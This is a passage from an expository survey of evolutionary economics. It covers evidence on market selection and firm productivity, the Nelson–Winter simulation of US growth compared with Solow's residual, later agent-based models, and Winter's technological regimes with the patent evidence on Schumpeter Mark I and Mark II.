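Productivity gaps between plants also last. Syverson reported that a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its productivity advantage from one year to the next. If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, 8 to 33 percent of it would remain after five years. The true figure is probably higher, because random errors in the yearly data make gaps appear to close faster than they do. Syverson also found that more productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists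 have studied.

However, most of these studies measure output by revenue, which depends on prices as well as efficiency. Suppose one bottle factory makes 12 crates per worker and sells them at $10, and another makes 10 crates per worker and sells them at $13 because it is the only supplier near a large brewery. The second factory is less efficient but takes in $130 per worker, compared with $120 at the first. If the second outlives the first, a researcher with only revenue data will conclude that the market rewarded efficiency.

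*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this problem by studying industries with separate data on prices and quantities. Plants that were more efficient in physical terms tended to charge lower prices, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Earlier research had therefore mixed two opposing influences on survival, efficiency and demand, and understated both. Markets select on profit, and a firm can be profitable because it produces at low cost or because its customers have few alternatives. This fits Nelson and Winter's theory, in which profit drives growth, but it means selection need not make an industry much more efficient.

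### From productivity to growth

In Nelson and Winter's models, more efficient firms earn more profit and use it to expand. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested both steps in *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), using data on manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004.

More productive firms were more profitable. On average across industries, productivity accounted for 35 percent of the variation in profitability in Italy and 42 percent in France. But profitability accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in sales growth in most industries. The direct link between productivity and growth was also weak, even when each firm's figures were averaged over four or five years to allow time for expansion. Productivity explained about 4 percent of the variation in growth, and in about half the industries its effect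 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models' investment rule, which turns profit into new capacity, therefore looks like their weak point.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) made a larger comparison in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, covering 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They used the formula from the bottle example, with shares of employment. In the median industry, the between component made up 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. The negative figure means that employment shifted slightly toward less productive firms. The freer American and British markets did not select more strongly than the French one.

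The between component varied widely by industry, with no consistent pattern across countries. It was 57 percent in French textiles and negative in textiles everywhere else. In computers and electronics it was 51 percent in Britain and −3 percent in Germany.

Dosi and colleagues also asked how well productivity predicts a firm's sales growth. This year's productivity, last year's and the firm's average together explained between 14 and 19 percent of the variation in the median industry, considerably more than in the Italian and French study. But nearly all of this explanatory power came from changes in productivity. A firm that became 10 percent more productive grew about 2 percentage points faster that year, while one that had been 10 percent more productive all along grew no faster than its rivals. This is a serious problem for the replicator equation, in which a firm gains share as long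 as it is better than average. Even the effect of productivity changes may partly reflect demand, since a large order can raise sales and output per worker in the same year.

Dosi and colleagues suggest that an industry, as defined in the statistics, contains many separate markets. A Fiat 500 does not compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari. If Audi produces more value per worker than Fiat, there is no reason to expect it to take Fiat's customers, but either company may gain on its direct rivals when it improves. This is plausible and would explain why changes in productivity matter more than its level, but testing it would require data on individual products. Dosi and colleagues also thought that some firms may simply be satisfied with their size.

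Their data could not distinguish a firm that had closed from one that had stopped filing accounts. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) provides more useful evidence on exit, using data on young American firms. More productive new firms were more likely to survive, but relative profitability had no significant effect, and the two together explained only a modest part of which firms closed. About half of all new firms close within five years, so markets eliminate many firms without selecting very strongly for productivity.

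### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newest research finds that change inside firms is the larger component, but the effect of shifts in market share is not always small or helpful.

Alais and Scott (2025), in *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics*, found that movements of labor between French firms lowered productivity from 2003 to 2022, although less so over time. The firms that closed were still among the least productive, as one would expect if markets select. But new firms had become less and less productive, so replacing old firms with new ones contributed less to productivity than before.

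Japan seems to have moved in the opposite direction. In *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026) analyzed accounts from about 237,000 firms a year on average. Improvement inside firms, especially large ones, drove productivity growth in the early 2000s. From 2015 to 2019, changes inside firms reduced productivity growth, which came largely from more productive and improving firms gaining share. They cautioned that shifts in share can also temporarily outweigh improvement inside firms during a downturn.

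Exit lowered Japanese productivity in every period from 2000 to 2019, as if the market were eliminating the wrong firms. About half of this effect came from mergers, which made up only about 8 percent of exits. Firms that disappeared in a merger had been 6 to 8 percent more productive than comparable survivors, whereas firms that closed, dissolved or went bankrupt had been less productive. Hodgson and Knudsen do not count a merger as a death, and excluding mergers removes much of the effect. Some of it remains because a few large, productive firms exited in other ways.

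In China's state-owned sector from 1999 to 2008, improvement within surviving firms accounted for about three-quarters of the rise in capital productivity and 61 percent of the rise in labor productivity, according to *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026). Exit in this study includes privatization, so it does not measure market selection.

By contrast, *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) attributes all of a slowdown between 2003 and 2015 to reallocation, which it estimates lowered productivity by nearly 1 percent a year. The method, which Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes introduced in 1996, subtracts the simple average of firms' productivity from the average weighted by market share, and treats a fall in that difference as worse allocation. But the difference can fall even when market shares stay the same. If the productivity of the larger bottle maker,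 which has 60 percent of the market, falls from 2.1 to 1.9 while its rival's stays at 1.1, the weighted average falls by 0.12 and the simple average by 0.10. The method counts the extra 0.02 as reallocation, although the only change was the fall in the larger firm's productivity.

Selection may also be weakening. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) found that job reallocation rates had fallen in all 19 countries studied. Firms' employment had also become less responsive to changes in their productivity, as it had in the United States.

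### Why the estimates disagree

Before these studies, economists often gave selection a larger role. Fukao and colleagues cite a 2000 survey that found that entry, exit and shifts in share among firms accounted for roughly half of productivity growth in developed economies. Part of the disagreement is about how to calculate selection's contribution.

Suppose the bottle makers' shares again move from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.6, but only the better firm improves, from 2 to 2.2. The average rises by 0.22, and three common methods divide it differently:

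| Method | Within | Between | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of old and new shares | 0.11 | 0.11 | none |
| Old shares | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Price equation | 0.12 | 0.10 | none |

The joint part arises because the firm that improved also grew. Fukao and colleagues report it separately and count it as reallocation, whereas Dosi and colleagues' formula splits it equally between the two components. In Japan the joint part made up nearly half of the positive contributions to growth from 2015 to 2019, so this choice greatly affects how much growth is attributed to reallocation.

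The measured effect of entry can be positive or negative depending on which average entrants are compared with. In the earlier example, entrants had a productivity of 1.5. Melitz and Polanec compare them with the survivors' new average of 1.7 and find that they lowered productivity. Fukao and colleagues compare entrants with the industry's old average, here 1.4, and would find that the same entrants raised it. Their positive entry effect for Japan therefore does not show that entrants were more productive than the surviving firms they competed with.

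The measurement of productivity is another source of disagreement. In *Decomposing Aggregate Productivity*, Pancost and Yeh (2022) used records of all American manufacturers from 1977 to 2012. Even with the same data and form of production function, different ways of estimating the function's parameters could change whether more productive firms appeared larger or smaller. Most productivity growth consistently came from within firms, and the growth from reallocation consistently came mainly from the exit of less productive firms. A study that leaves out exit, like the four-country comparison, may therefore miss the most effective part of selection.

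Researchers also often have data on only a sample of firms. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, showed that the usual formulas give biased results when applied to a sample, and that correcting the bias meaningfully changed the results for India.

The length of time considered may matter most for the theory. In the four-country data, the standard deviation of yearly sales growth was between 20 and 40 percent, so luck and other influences can hide a small, steady advantage. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 percent, and productive firms with half the market grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster than average while the rest grow 1.5 points slower. Productivity then explains only about half of 1 percent of the variation in growth in any year, but after thirty years the productive firms would have 71 percent of the market.

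This defense of selection works only if the advantage lasts. If productive firms lose a fifth of their lead every year, which is the slow end of Syverson's range, their faster growth adds up to much less, and their share never reaches 54 percent. Weaker firms then catch up through improvement and imitation before selection has had much effect. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found some sign of slower forces in Sweden, where firms of the same age became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017, but only among older firms. A model with widening differences in productivity reproduces this pattern, but it assumes that the differences are permanent.

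### What the results mean for the theory

The large and lasting gaps between firms support the evolutionary theory over static theory, but not over dynamic optimizing theory. As Dosi and colleagues pointed out, the weak growth of more productive firms counts against both the evolutionary and the dynamic optimizing theory, because both predict that efficient firms will expand.

Evidence of weak selection is more damaging to the evolutionary theory, however, because that theory relies on selection to explain how an industry can behave sensibly when its managers do not optimize. If firms with better routines hardly grow faster, selection cannot explain much of that behavior, at least over the periods researchers have studied.

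Evolutionary economists can correctly reply that their theory always included learning inside firms, by innovation or imitation. But this makes the theory harder to test. Because it allows any mixture of search and selection, it does not predict a small between-firm component, and finding one is only weak evidence for it. A large within-firm component does not show that firms satisfice or search locally either. A perfectly optimizing firm that buys a better machine also raises its output per worker, and the formula counts that gain as within-firm.

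A better reply is that these studies follow firms, while the theory is also about routines. Suppose half an industry uses technique A, with a productivity of 1, and half uses technique B, with a productivity of 2. If every firm using A copies B and no firm's market share changes, average productivity rises from 1.5 to 2, and the whole increase comes from changes within firms. But if we track techniques instead of firms, the whole increase comes from a shift between techniques, because B's share rises from half the market to all of it and neither technique's productivity changes. Weak selection among firms is therefore compatible with strong selection among routines, although in this example managers did the selecting by deciding what to copy.

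To measure this, researchers would need records of each firm's practices, like those Bloom and his colleagues kept for the Indian weaving firms. Company accounts do not include this information.

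## The simulation of United States productivity growth

In a simulated economy, the computer can record every firm's technique in every year. Nelson, Winter and Schuette (1976) built such an economy in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* to find out whether firms that follow routines could produce growth like that of the United States. Nelson and Winter made this simulation the core of chapter 9 of their 1982 book.

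### Solow's residual

They wanted to reproduce data from a famous 1957 paper by the American economist Robert Solow. Output per hour of work in the United States had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow asked how much of the increase came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. He assumed that the whole economy has a production function, like the textbook firm's, and that technical change shifts it upward over time. If employers pay each input what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of national income shows how strongly output responds to capital. Solow could then calculate

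growth from technical change = growth of output per hour − capital's share × growth of capital per hour

Capital per hour of work had risen by about 30 percent, and capital received about a third of national income, so the extra capital alone would have raised output per hour by about 10 percent. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the increase in output per hour to technical change, which he had measured but not explained. Economists call this portion the Solow residual.

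Nelson and Winter set themselves a standard, which Gräbner quotes in the university lecture slides *Evolutorische Wachstumstheorie*. An evolutionary theory had to explain growth in the whole economy nearly as well as the established theory did. It also had to explain much better how technical change happens, and connect what goes on inside firms to the national totals.

### One firm in the model

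Every firm in the model makes the same product, which stands for the whole of national output. A technique consists of two numbers, the labor and the capital that a firm needs to make one unit of output. An extra worker without extra capital adds no output, so a firm can replace labor with capital only by changing its technique.

Consider a firm that needs 0.5 units of labor and 2 units of capital per unit of output, and measure wages in units of output too. Its return on capital is what remains after wages, divided by the capital:

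return = (1 − wage × labor per unit) / capital per unit

At a wage of 1.2, the firm's return is (1 − 0.6) / 2, or 20 percent. Firms in the model satisfice, searching only when their return falls below 16 percent, a threshold that Silverberg and Verspagen call arbitrary, so this firm keeps its technique. If the wage rises to 1.4, its return falls to 15 percent and it starts to search.

Suppose the firm finds a technique that needs 0.4 units of labor and 2.1 of capital. The return would be 0.44 / 2.1, or about 21 percent, so the firm adopts it. At the old wage, the technique would have earned nearly 25 percent, so the firm could have gained by switching much earlier. It had not searched for a new technique then because it was satisfied with a return of 20 percent.

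Gräbner's version of the model also subtracts a fixed charge per unit of capital from profit. Including that charge here would lower the return on both techniques by the same number of percentage points. This could affect when the firm starts to search, but not which technique it prefers.

### Search, investment and wages

A searching firm either imitates or looks for something new, and chance decides which, with fixed probabilities. If it imitates, its chance of finding a particular technique is proportional to the share of national output that other firms make with it. If it looks for something new, it draws on a finite pool of undiscovered techniques and is more likely to find those that resemble its own. Write a for the present technique's needs, a′ for the new one's, and L and K for labor and capital. The distance between the techniques is

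ωL × |ln aL − ln a′L| + ωK × |ln aK − ln a′K|

where the weights ωL and ωK add up to 1. The chance of discovery falls in a straight line as the distance grows.

The weights let the modeler make some kinds of change easier than others. With equal weights, the technique in the example is 0.136 away from the old one, and so is a technique that saves capital instead, using 0.525 units of labor and 1.6 of capital. If labor's weight is 0.25 and capital's is 0.75, the labor-saving technique is 0.092 away and the capital-saving one 0.180, so the firm is more likely to find the labor-saving one. The firm also becomes more likely to find techniques that need much more labor, but at high wages it will reject most of those.

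Firms estimate the return on a new technique with some random error, so they sometimes adopt a worse technique or turn down a better one. Once a firm has found a technique, it can switch all its capital to it at once for free.

After paying dividends, a firm invests its remaining profit in new capital, while each unit of its existing capital has a 4 percent chance of wearing out each period. If dividends equal 2 percent of its capital, the firm in the example grows by 14 percent per period at the old wage, by 9 percent after the wage rises, and by about 15 percent once it has switched. With the same dividends, a firm with a return below 6 percent shrinks.

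New firms can also enter the market. Some firms in the model have no capital but still search for techniques, and if one finds a technique with an expected return above 16 percent, it enters with a probability of 25 percent. The computer draws the firm's starting capital at random.

All firms pay the same wage, which depends on how much labor they want in total:

wage = a + b × (N / (1 + g)^t)^c

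N is the labor that all firms demand in period t, g is the growth rate of the labor supply, and a, b and c are constants. The wage rises whenever demand for labor grows faster than supply.

The wage keeps the economy growing. When firms do well, they expand and hire, which raises the wage. This lowers returns, and more firms fall below a 16 percent return and begin to search. At the higher wage they tend to keep techniques that need less labor, so output per worker rises. They can then afford to expand again, which raises the wage further. Firms that would otherwise have stayed as they were have to improve because they and their competitors have expanded.

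### Sixteen artificial histories

Nelson and Winter calibrated the model to Solow's data and ran it 16 times, once for each combination of high and low values of four parameters. They judged that the simulated paths of output, capital, labor and wages broadly resembled the American ones. They concluded from this only that it is "not reasonable to dismiss an evolutionary theory" on the grounds that it cannot explain the growth of whole economies.

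They also ran regressions on the simulated results to estimate the effect of each parameter. The table gives the effects that Silverberg and Verspagen list, with a dash where they mention none. Concentration is the largest firms' share of the market.

| Change in the model | Technical change | Capital per worker | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can find more distant techniques | faster | higher | lower |
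| Firms imitate more and innovate less | – | higher | lower |
| Firms pay higher dividends | slower | lower | – |
| Search favors saving labor | – | higher | – |

Most of these effects are easy to understand. If firms pay out more of their profit as dividends, they invest and hire less, wages rise more slowly, and firms have less reason to look for ways to save labor. If firms imitate more, the weaker ones catch up before the leaders can outgrow them.

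Chance affects every run, and 16 runs are very few. The estimated effect of a parameter compares eight runs with eight others, which averages out some of the chance variation. But because each combination of settings was run only once, the results don't show how much two runs with identical settings would differ. Windrum made the related point about the method in general that a model's ability to generate a known pattern doesn't show that the pattern survives changes in the parameters or the random draws.

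### What a good fit is worth

Nelson and Winter objected to Solow's sharp distinction between adding capital and improving technology. The firm in the example illustrates their objection, because when it switched techniques, its capital per worker rose from 4 to 5.25 and its output per worker from 2 to 2.5. At the wage of 1.4, profit rose from 30 to 44 percent of the firm's income, and the average of the two shares is 37 percent.

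The logarithm of capital per worker rose by 0.27 and that of output per worker by 0.22. Under Solow's method, 0.37 × 0.27 = 0.10 of the output growth is attributed to capital and the other 0.12 to technical change. But the firm took only one step, adopting a technique it had found. It had no production function in Solow's sense, so it did not add capital along one function and then move to a better one.

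An economist who saw only national totals could easily miss this, because a production function can fit data from an economy that does not have one. Shaikh (2005), in *Nonlinear Dynamics and Pseudo-Production Functions*, started from an accounting identity:

output = wage × labor + profit rate × capital

This is always true, since profit is defined as whatever remains after wages. Now suppose that wages and profits keep roughly constant shares of income, sL and sK. The identity then implies that

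growth of output ≈ sL × growth of labor + sK × growth of capital + (sL × growth of the wage + sK × growth of the profit rate)

This equation has the same form as the Cobb-Douglas function, the production function economists use most, with the part in parentheses where the technical change term would be. The equation holds whatever techniques firms use and however they choose them. In the example, the wage stayed at 1.4 while the profit rate rose from 15 to 21 percent, a rise of 0.33 in logarithms. Multiplying that rise by profit's average share of 0.37 gives 0.12, the same figure that Solow's method attributed to technical change.

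To test how misleading a good fit can be, Shaikh simulated an economy in which every technique had fixed input requirements, as in Nelson and Winter's model. A Cobb-Douglas function with a time trend explained 99.9 percent of the variation in output per worker in the simulation and almost 98 percent in American data from 1948 to 2000.

Besides a close fit, Solow had wanted the estimated effect of capital to match capital's share of income. By that standard, the function failed on both sets of data. In the simulated economy, the estimate was 2 percent and the true share was 16 percent. In the American data, the estimate was 40 percent and the true share was 19 percent. When Shaikh used yearly growth rates of output per worker instead of levels, the function explained almost nothing. He also reported that another economist, John McCombie, had run this kind of test on Solow's own 1957 data and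 found an effect of capital statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In 1987 Solow wrote that economists use aggregate production functions, his own tool, with a bad conscience, because nobody believes that a true one exists.

The close fit of a production function is therefore poor evidence for the theory behind it. Nelson and Winter's match has much the same weakness, because the identity also holds in their simulation. Once a model has produced plausible paths for output, labor, capital and wages, the return on capital follows by arithmetic and can't count as another success. Optimizing firms could also have produced similar totals. The simulation does show that a model of growth needs neither optimization nor an aggregate production function, and that was enough to answer the objection that Nelson and Winter's theory could not explain growth.

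Silverberg and Verspagen found this result useful but too limited to build on. They wanted an evolutionary theory to produce new findings, not just match the established theory on the questions it already addressed. They also noted that Nelson and Winter had validated the model on a single data set, and that the pattern in those data became less secure when productivity growth slowed in the 1970s. According to Gräbner, both Solow's model and Nelson and Winter's fit the later data considerably worse.

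Another limitation is that the modelers decided which techniques were in the pool, and output per worker can double only if the pool contains techniques that need half as much labor. The simulation explains how firms get from worse techniques to better ones and why some take so long, but not why there were better techniques to find. It therefore doesn't account for some of what Solow left unexplained in 1957.

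### The reply from differences among firms

Nelson and Winter had a good answer to the complaint that they had only matched Solow, because their model also makes predictions about individual firms, which Solow's model leaves out. Their simulated firms differ in size and technique, and they wrote that they intended these details "to be subject to test." Windrum describes this as a two-step method, in which modelers first check that the model matches the aggregate data and then ask whether it also explains something further, in this case why a few firms are much larger than the rest and why market shares keep changing. Gräbner reports that the simulated distribution of firm sizes was roughly consistent with real distributions.

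This is an advantage over Solow's model, but the test was not very demanding, because models in which firms grow purely by luck also produce a few very large firms and many small ones. Dynamic optimizing models with uncertain research can do the same.

The investment rule is a better test of the model. Bottazzi and colleagues found only a weak link between firms' profits and their growth, which counts against the rule. The simulation could still get the national totals right, because if profits raise investment somewhere in the economy, total capital will grow in much the same way whether or not the most profitable firms are the ones that expand.

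### Models with results of their own

Some of Nelson and Winter's successors produced new findings. Silverberg and Verspagen describe a 1989 model by John Conlisk that is simple enough to solve without a computer. In it, new plants build on the best existing plants, but their productivity varies at random. Without this variation, no plant would be better than the others and growth would stop. Conlisk showed that the model economy grows faster if new plants vary more, knowledge spreads faster, or people save more. When he replaced this process with Solow's assumption that technical change comes from outside the economy, the savings rate no longer affected long-run growth.

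Silverberg and Doris Lehnert dropped the assumption that switching techniques is free. In their model, a technique is built into machines, so it spreads only as firms buy new machines and scrap old ones. Innovations arrive at random, but the growth rate moves in long, irregular waves. Each technique spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again until a better one displaces it, a pattern historians of technology have repeatedly observed.

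In Silverberg and Verspagen's models, firms spend money on research, and the rule for how much to spend can evolve. Firms occasionally make small random changes to their rules, and slow-growing firms are more likely to copy another firm's rule. If research is productive enough, most firms eventually spend at a similar rate, close to that of real high-technology industries. An economy that starts without research first goes through a long period of slow growth in which one firm at a time dominates the market. It ends up with rapid technical change and many firms of similar size.

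Firms in these models settle on a realistic amount of research even though none of them calculates the best amount. Endogenous growth theory, in which firms choose their research spending to maximize expected profit, has comparable results, so this result does not help decide between the two theories.

Other modelers questioned whether firms should follow fixed rules. Kwasnicki, in *Evolutionary models' comparative analysis*, reports a simulation by Murat Yildizoglu in which some firms always spent the same fraction of their profit on research, as in earlier models, while others adjusted the fraction based on experience. The firms that learned generally came to dominate their industry. Yildizoglu concluded that models without learning seriously underestimate how well industries perform. This result fits poorly with a theory that emphasizes persistence, although a regular way of adjusting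 research spending would count as one of Nelson and Winter's procedures for changing other routines.

In 1993, Francesca Chiaromonte and Giovanni Dosi built a more detailed model in which some firms made machines and others used them. Silverberg and Verspagen noted that Chiaromonte and Dosi had reported only one run and had described the simulated series as "plausible." Evolutionary models and their rivals had both become more sophisticated since 1982, but Silverberg and Verspagen thought the argument for the evolutionary models had not changed.

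### Adding demand

Firms in Nelson and Winter's model can always sell whatever they make, and the wage balances the supply of labor with the demand for it. The model therefore cannot produce a recession in which factories stand idle for lack of customers. It also leaves out any spending of the dividends that firms pay.

Most current models in this tradition are agent-based, meaning that the modeler gives many firms and households their own rules and their interactions produce the national totals. In *Agent-based Macroeconomics*, Dosi and Roventini (2025) present a family of such models called "Schumpeter meeting Keynes." The name refers to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who attributed slumps to a lack of spending. In these models, innovation raises productivity, but firms also depend on demand, so the same simulation can generate long-run growth and business cycles.

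Nomaler, Spinola and Verspagen (2025), in *Evolutionary Selection and Keynes–Schumpeter Macroeconomics*, also combine the two, and productivity growth in their model comes from research. The model is stock-flow consistent, which means that every payment is income for someone in the model and every debt is someone else's asset. This keeps money from disappearing, as dividends do in the 1982 model, and lets researchers trace how a change in wages or profits affects spending.

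Other recent models include many countries or a government, whereas the original covered one country and had no government. Dosi and Roventini (2024), in *Evolutionary Growth Theory*, simulate firms in many countries and industries that compete in international markets. The countries grow, but large income differences between them persist. Borsato and Lorentz (2025) add governments that spend part of national income on research, either broadly or on missions aimed at particular sectors. Borsato and Lorentz favor agent-based models for studying these policies because the modeler knows exactly what rules the simulated firms follow. That makes it easier to trace why a policy works in the simulation, but whether it would work in a real economy depends on how closely actual firms resemble the simulated ones.

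These models explain much more than the 1982 simulation did, but they also have more parameters to adjust, so forecasting is a better test of them than reproducing known patterns. *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) calibrated a model to Italian data and used it to forecast the Italian economy. If models of this kind regularly forecast better than models with optimizing firms, that would be stronger evidence for the theory than Nelson and Winter's match with Solow's data. Economists would still have to check whether the improvement came from the simulated firms' rules or just from more detailed data.

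## Technological regimes: when entrants innovate and when incumbents do

Evolutionary economists have also asked who innovates in a given industry, which is a narrower question than how a whole economy grows and easier to test. Schumpeter gave two answers. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (published in German in 1911), the innovator is an entrepreneur, typically an outsider who starts a new firm and takes business from the old ones. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), large companies innovate in their own laboratories, and entrepreneurs are becoming obsolete. Economists call these patterns Schumpeter Mark I and Schumpeter Mark II.

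Schumpeter seems to have thought that Mark II was replacing Mark I, but entrepreneurs did not disappear. Winter (1983), in *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes*, argued that new firms are a major source of innovation in some industries and not in others because industries differ in their technological regime, meaning the conditions under which firms innovate.

### Research as a purchase of chances

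Winter started from a model of competition through innovation that he and Nelson had developed in the 1970s, and which they used in Nelson and Winter (1978), *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition*. All firms make the same product, and their techniques differ only in productivity, here output per unit of capital. A firm spends an amount r on innovative research for each unit of its capital K. Its probability of getting a chance to innovate in a given period is

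a × r × K

where a is the yield of research. Chances to imitate work in the same way, with their own yield and spending. A firm with a chance to innovate draws a new technique at random, and a firm with a chance to imitate sees one that a rival is using. It then keeps the best of what it has:

next productivity = max(present, discovered, copied)

As usual in these models, the market sets a price and firms fund their growth from profit, with some borrowing in this model. Profit per unit of capital is price times productivity, minus production costs and research spending.

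Even if all firms start out identical, some will become much larger than others. A firm that happens to draw a better technique uses it on all its capital, earns more and expands. Because its chances of finding further improvements are proportional to its capital, it then finds them more often, and each one is worth more to it. Earlier theories attributed differences in firm size to random growth but left the source of the randomness unexplained, and Nelson and Winter traced it to the uncertainty of research.

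In their simulations, concentration depended on how fast the potential for higher productivity grew, how well imitation worked, and how much large firms held back investment to avoid lowering the price. Under the usual form of this restraint, a firm with market share s expands only if the price is more than e / (e − s) times its unit cost, where e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is 1, a firm with 10 percent of the market expands once the price is 11 percent above its unit cost, while a firm with 40 percent waits until the price is 67 percent above.

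Innovators also have to survive competition from imitators. Winter set the first firm in the industry to spend 2 percent of its capital a year on innovative research. A rival that has copied its technique sells as much per unit of capital at the same price without paying for that research, so it has more money to invest. Market selection can therefore favor either strategy, depending on how often research succeeds and how long rivals take to copy the results.

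### Winter's two artificial industries

Winter added the entry of new firms to this model. He thought that people who start a fried chicken business, for example, usually have a good recipe already and wonder whether they could make money from it, and that they rarely set out to invent a recipe and make millions. If so, the number of innovative entrants should depend on how many people outside the industry come across the relevant knowledge.

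He simulated 40 years of an industry twice. Both runs had the same founding firm and the same demand, and in both, technical knowledge advanced by 4 percent a year. A new technique stayed hidden from imitators for two years on average, and someone outside the industry could be expected to have a usable idea once every five years. Winter changed two things:

- **The yield of research.** In the "entrepreneurial" regime, a great deal of relevant research goes on outside the industry, but research of any kind seldom succeeds. In the "routinized" regime, there is a tenth as much outside research, and all research is ten times as likely to succeed. Outsiders therefore have equally many ideas in both regimes. But a firm with a tenth of the industry's capital and the founder's research policy innovates about once in fifty years in the entrepreneurial regime, and about once in five in the routinized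 one.
- **How much an innovation replaces.** In the entrepreneurial regime, an innovation is a complete new technique. In the routinized regime, it improves only part of a technique, so the result is typically the geometric mean of what the new knowledge makes possible and what the firm could do before. A newcomer has to combine its idea with public knowledge, which allows a productivity of only 0.133.

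After twenty years, new knowledge makes a productivity of about 0.30 possible. In the entrepreneurial regime, a newcomer with a typical idea starts at 0.30. In the routinized regime, the newcomer starts at √(0.30 × 0.133) = 0.20, while an established firm already at 0.28 reaches √(0.30 × 0.28) = 0.29 with an equally good idea. At a price that just covers the established firm's production costs, the newcomer would recover only about 70 percent of its own.

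| Result after 40 years | Entrepreneurial | Routinized |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations by new firms, excluding the founder | 8 | 3 |
| Innovations by established firms | 4 | 68 |
| Number of firms | 14 | 8 |
| Market share of the largest firm | 16% | 39% |
| Average age of the three largest firms | 15 years | 32 years |
| Innovative research as a share of sales | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Average productivity | 0.45 | 0.61 |

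The entrepreneurial industry was sometimes concentrated too, but not for long. A firm that entered in year 20 held more than half the market ten years later. By year 40 it had lost ground to imitators and its share had fallen to 16 percent. By then, a firm less than two years old had a secret technique that was 28 percent more productive.

Winter also calculated how much shifts in market share alone had changed the industry's average spending on innovative research, a between component like those economists calculate for productivity. The founder spent 0.5 percent of its capital per quarter on this research. Over the whole run, selection worked against innovators in the entrepreneurial regime, where these shifts lowered the average by about 0.1 percentage points, and favored them in the routinized regime, where the shifts raised it by 0.04 points.

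Winter built part of the contrast into the model by making research ten times as productive in the routinized regime. But the ratio of innovations by established firms to innovations by new firms rose about 45-fold, from 0.5 to almost 23. Some of the rest came from the handicap on newcomers, whose last entry with an innovation came after nine years. Established firms also came to spend more on research where it was profitable. Winter changed research productivity and the handicap on newcomers together, so the results do not show which mattered more. He also ran each regime only once, and he fairly presented the runs as extended numerical examples.

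### Four dimensions and what they predict

To test the idea on real industries, economists needed to describe a regime in terms they could measure. Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo (2000), in *Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation*, used four dimensions:

- **Opportunity** is how likely a firm is to innovate for a given amount spent on search.
- **Ease of protection**, which economists call appropriability, is how well innovators can prevent copying and profit from what they have found.
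- **Cumulativeness** is how far new innovations build on earlier ones, so that firms that have innovated before are more likely to do so again.
- **Type of knowledge** is generic if it is broad, like the results of basic science, and specific if it is aimed at particular applications.

They predicted how each would affect the share of innovations by newcomers, the concentration of innovation in a few firms, and the stability of the ranking of innovators. They made no prediction about how the type of knowledge would affect stability.

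| Condition | Newcomers' share | Concentration | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More opportunity | higher | either | either |
| Easier protection | lower | higher | higher |
| More cumulative | lower | higher | higher |
| More generic knowledge | lower | higher | – |
| More specific knowledge | higher | lower | – |

Greater technological opportunity gives outsiders more to try, but it can also help a leader extend its lead if the leader can protect its innovations and build on them. Because the theory allows either result, neither can count against it, and the effect of opportunity tests the theory only through its prediction about newcomers' share.

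The prediction about generic knowledge is also less secure than it looks. Anyone can read published physics, and Winter's reasoning suggests that widely available knowledge should help newcomers. Breschi and colleagues predicted the opposite because a firm usually needs its own research experience to use basic science. Their argument is reasonable, but one could have explained either result afterward. Winter's simulations did not test the effect of ease of protection, which was the same in both runs.

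### The evidence from patents

In the 1990s, Franco Malerba and Luigi Orsenigo first checked whether Schumpeter's two patterns exist. Using American and European patents, they found that technologies fell into two groups that closely resembled Mark I and Mark II. The same technology tended to show the same pattern in different countries.

The later study measured these differences using applications to the European Patent Office from 1978 to 1991 by firms and institutions in Germany, Britain and Italy. In civil engineering, the top four applicants accounted for 10 percent of applications on average, and newcomers to the technology made 64 percent of those filed from 1986 on. In organic chemicals, the top four accounted for 49 percent and newcomers for 11 percent.

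Breschi and colleagues combined concentration, stability and newcomers' share into an index of how closely a technology fits Mark II. Of 26 technologies, 9 were Mark I in all three countries and 9 were Mark II in all three. If a coin toss had decided the pattern in each country, only about 7 of the 26 would have matched across all three. This is good evidence that the pattern depends on something about the technology. Stability is only relative, though, since organic chemicals was the only one of these 18 technologies with a positive average correlation between firms' ranks in the earlier and later years.

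To find out what the pattern depends on, they used a survey in which research managers at large European manufacturers rated conditions from 1 to 5. They matched the answers from 437 business units to the patent data. Technologies were closer to Mark II where managers considered patents and secrecy more effective, where frequent improvements made products harder to imitate, and where basic science mattered more. They were closer to Mark I where applied science and outside sources of knowledge mattered more. All these effects were statistically significant and in the predicted direction.

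The effects were modest. Ease of protection was the sum of four ratings, and raising all four by one point was associated with a 4.4 percentage point lower newcomers' share, compared with a gap of 53 points between civil engineering and organic chemicals. The regime variables and country differences together explained 12 percent of the variation in the Mark II index. They explained almost 40 percent of the variation in newcomers' share, but much of that probably reflects differences between countries, since the share was 27 points higher in Italy than in Germany under otherwise similar conditions.

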